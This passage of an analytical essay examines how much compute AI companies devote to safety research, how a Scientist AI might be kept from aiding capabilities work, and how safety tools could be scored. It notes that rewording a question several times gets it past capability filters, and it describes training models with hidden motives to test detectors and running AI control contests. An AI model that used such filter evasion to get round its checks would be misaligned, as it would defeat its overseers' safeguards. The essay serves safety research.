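The 25% comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The proposal also assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, so AI at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified and that the commitment wouldn't be enough. The commitment would take effect only five points before the estimated level at which AI outperforms top human experts, but it might set a useful precedent.

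### What has anyone promised in 2026?

By December 2026, no laboratory, funder or government appears to have reserved a fixed share of AI research capacity for safety in a way that outsiders can check.

Anthropic has probably done the most to show what share of its computing power goes to safety. It plans to host outside evaluators, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and would monitor measurements such as its use of computing power. But its 6% figure for safety is an estimate, not a promised minimum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* notes that the figure covers only 13–20 July, and a company could choose a week that makes it look good. The 6% is also a share of research computing power only, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power must be smaller.

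OpenAI has accepted a large compute overhead for safety, but it goes to monitoring rather than research. Constantin (2026) reported the overhead in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, after OpenAI paused some of its training. A 20% overhead is one-sixth of total compute, so if a company could count monitoring towards a 25% minimum, it could meet much of the requirement without doing any more safety research.

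The agreement that six AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't reserve research capacity for safety either. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its commitments are voluntary, although it provides for external assessors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This body could set rules for measuring safety research, but the three companies would be checking themselves.

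Grants are easier to check. The UK's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant is therefore at most about £450,000, which pays for researchers but not for many large experiments.

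By comparison, 11 technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and tools for a US programme on AI in science, as The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reported in October. OpenAI pledged $200 million, more than 25 times its contribution to the Alignment Project. Credits aren't cash, and the White House didn't say how it valued them or when the companies would deliver them. Still, the pledge suggests that companies could offer safety researchers far more computing power if they wanted to.

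### Tools that are little use for building agents

A developer could instead restrict the tool by training it on narrow data or limiting what it will answer. Either method could raise a_s without raising a_c much.

Dalrymple and colleagues' proof-writer, which would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, is an example of the narrow-data approach. Its narrow training would also make it less useful for safety research. A model trained on nothing about how developers train AI can't advise an engineer on building agents, but it also can't interpret an honesty test. And if the developer released the model's weights, a company could train it further on the missing material.

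Filters that block capabilities questions are easy to get around. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of these questions. If an engineer words each question in five different ways and the filter judges each version independently, at least one version will get through 41% of the time. Many questions, such as "Why does this agent give up on long tasks?", wouldn't need disguising because a safety researcher might ask them too.

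In principle, the operator of a Scientist AI could set its guardrail to treat helping someone build a more capable agent as a harm. But many useful answers about how AI works would make that harm slightly more likely, so a strict limit on its probability would block much of safety research, and a loose one would let most capabilities questions through.

It may be easier to restrict who uses the tool. A developer could keep the model on its own computers, give accounts only to approved safety researchers and review a sample of their questions. Researchers at AI companies could still pass the answers to colleagues, so this would work best for academics and non-profits. But limiting access to those groups would exclude many of the people who work with the most advanced models.

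### Who could use a Scientist AI?

LawZero doesn't appear to have published rules on who may use a Scientist AI or for what. In its job advertisements, it lists three purposes for non-agentic AI: speeding up scientific discovery, overseeing agents, and improving the understanding of AI's risks and how to avoid them. The first could include capabilities research. LawZero also believes that AI should be a global public good, which suggests wide access. When LawZero announced seven appointments, its executive director, Sam Ramadori, called an effective governance structure essential to its goals, so its leaders may eventually set rules on access and use.

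LawZero couldn't forbid all use of its system in agents without abandoning its own plans. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that after building the guardrail, LawZero intends to design an agentic Scientist AI with similar safety guarantees, because agents are what "the world is demanding and building". A more realistic rule might allow agents only with the guardrail attached, but someone would have to inspect how each company used the system.

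### Giving safety research a score

Safety researchers can turn some of their fuzzy problems into measurable ones without an AI company's permission. This raises a_s directly, because weak feedback is the main reason safety research falls behind in the seven-factor forecast. Anthropic's August study shows how much a clear score can help agents find fixes.

Suppose researchers want a tool that finds hidden motives in AI models. They could train 50 models to have a hidden motive, keep 50 ordinary models for comparison and test whether the tool can tell them apart. If it flags 45 of the models with a hidden motive and five of the ordinary ones, it has classified 90% correctly. An AI could then try thousands of changes to the tool and keep those that raise that percentage.

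The score can mislead people about how well the tool will work in practice. If only one real model in 20 has a hidden motive, the same tool will correctly flag 4.5% of all models and wrongly flag 9.5%, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Planted motives may also be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers should therefore vary how they plant them and keep some test models secret, though both take time.

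Companies could exploit public tests by training their models to pass them. Spillover into agent development is a smaller risk, as long as the tests don't mostly measure general ability.

Safety researchers can also prepare by writing detailed project plans, putting their datasets in a form that AI can use, and building research pipelines that can run on each new model. They could simulate contests in which one AI tries to do harm and another tries to stop it, which would give research on AI control a clear measure of success.

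### Building safety applications early

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought made a broader proposal to bring forward AI applications that help people deal with extreme risks, such as tools for automating alignment research, forecasting, negotiating and detecting dangerous pathogens.

General progress in AI would eventually produce many of these applications anyway, so people might bring one forward by only a few weeks or months. Forethought's researchers think this could still matter, because AI's abilities can change a lot in that time, and a small change in timing could put a protective application ahead of a dangerous one. Suppose ordinary progress would produce a good AI reviewer of safety arguments in 18 months and a dangerous agent in 16. Bringing the reviewer forward by four months would put it two months ahead of the agent.

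They suggest four ways to bring an application forward:

- **Data and tests.** Collect examples of good work, including notes and early drafts, and create tests that developers can use to improve the application.
- **Adaptation.** Build software around an existing model, or train it further for the task.
- **Computing power.** Persuade companies and governments to spend more of it on the application.
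- **Adoption.** Make the application easy to use, and make sure the people who need it trust it and are ready to use it.

They mostly exclude better learning algorithms, which are usually too general to favour one application. General progress may make the rest of the work obsolete, since next year's ordinary model might outperform this year's specialised tool. They argue that the tool may still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or leaves lasting benefits, such as better training data. In the example, the next generation of models would make the specialised reviewer unnecessary after four months, but by then researchers could have used the reviewer to assess the dangerous agent.

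Forethought's researchers wanted about 30% of people working on existential risk to be focusing on this already. One reader preferred 5%. He thought collecting the data wouldn't take long and businesses and politicians would pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, so the priority should be safety research. The researchers replied that by the same logic, the company leading the race will also want to automate safety research. Both have a point, but that company has the strongest incentive to fund the safety work it needs for its next product and may neglect research on later systems.

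### What would a company give up?

A company that owns a good research tool usually has more to gain by using it on capabilities, because better models bring in customers and investment. Delaying capabilities researchers by a month for each model would slow the company in the example by 18 days of progress a year. If it adopted the nine-month rule alone, it would lose nearly five months a year. A company might accept the smaller loss voluntarily, but getting it to accept the larger one would almost certainly require regulation that also bound its competitors.

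After the White House agreement, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic's list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company without the best models can't study them before anyone else or set an example for its rivals, but it could use the same argument to justify almost any amount of capabilities research. The critic also objected to Anthropic's heavy spending on automating AI development, and to its decision to drop its earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. A company could also drop a promise that takes effect only when AI becomes more dangerous.

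Companies do sometimes accept losses for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the critic with examples, including delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biological information very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples were expensive for the company. They show that a company can resist commercial pressure, but a one-off delay is easier to accept than giving safety research a permanent claim on the company's best tools and chips.

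Some safety research also pays for itself. Customers don't want agents that delete their files or leak their data, so companies will automate work on those problems without much outside pressure. They have less reason to study how a superintelligent AI might behave, because that research probably won't improve next year's products. AI Futures Project warns that even limits on a company's monthly risk may not encourage enough long-term alignment research. Public funding could do more for this work, especially if it came with computing power and early access to new models.
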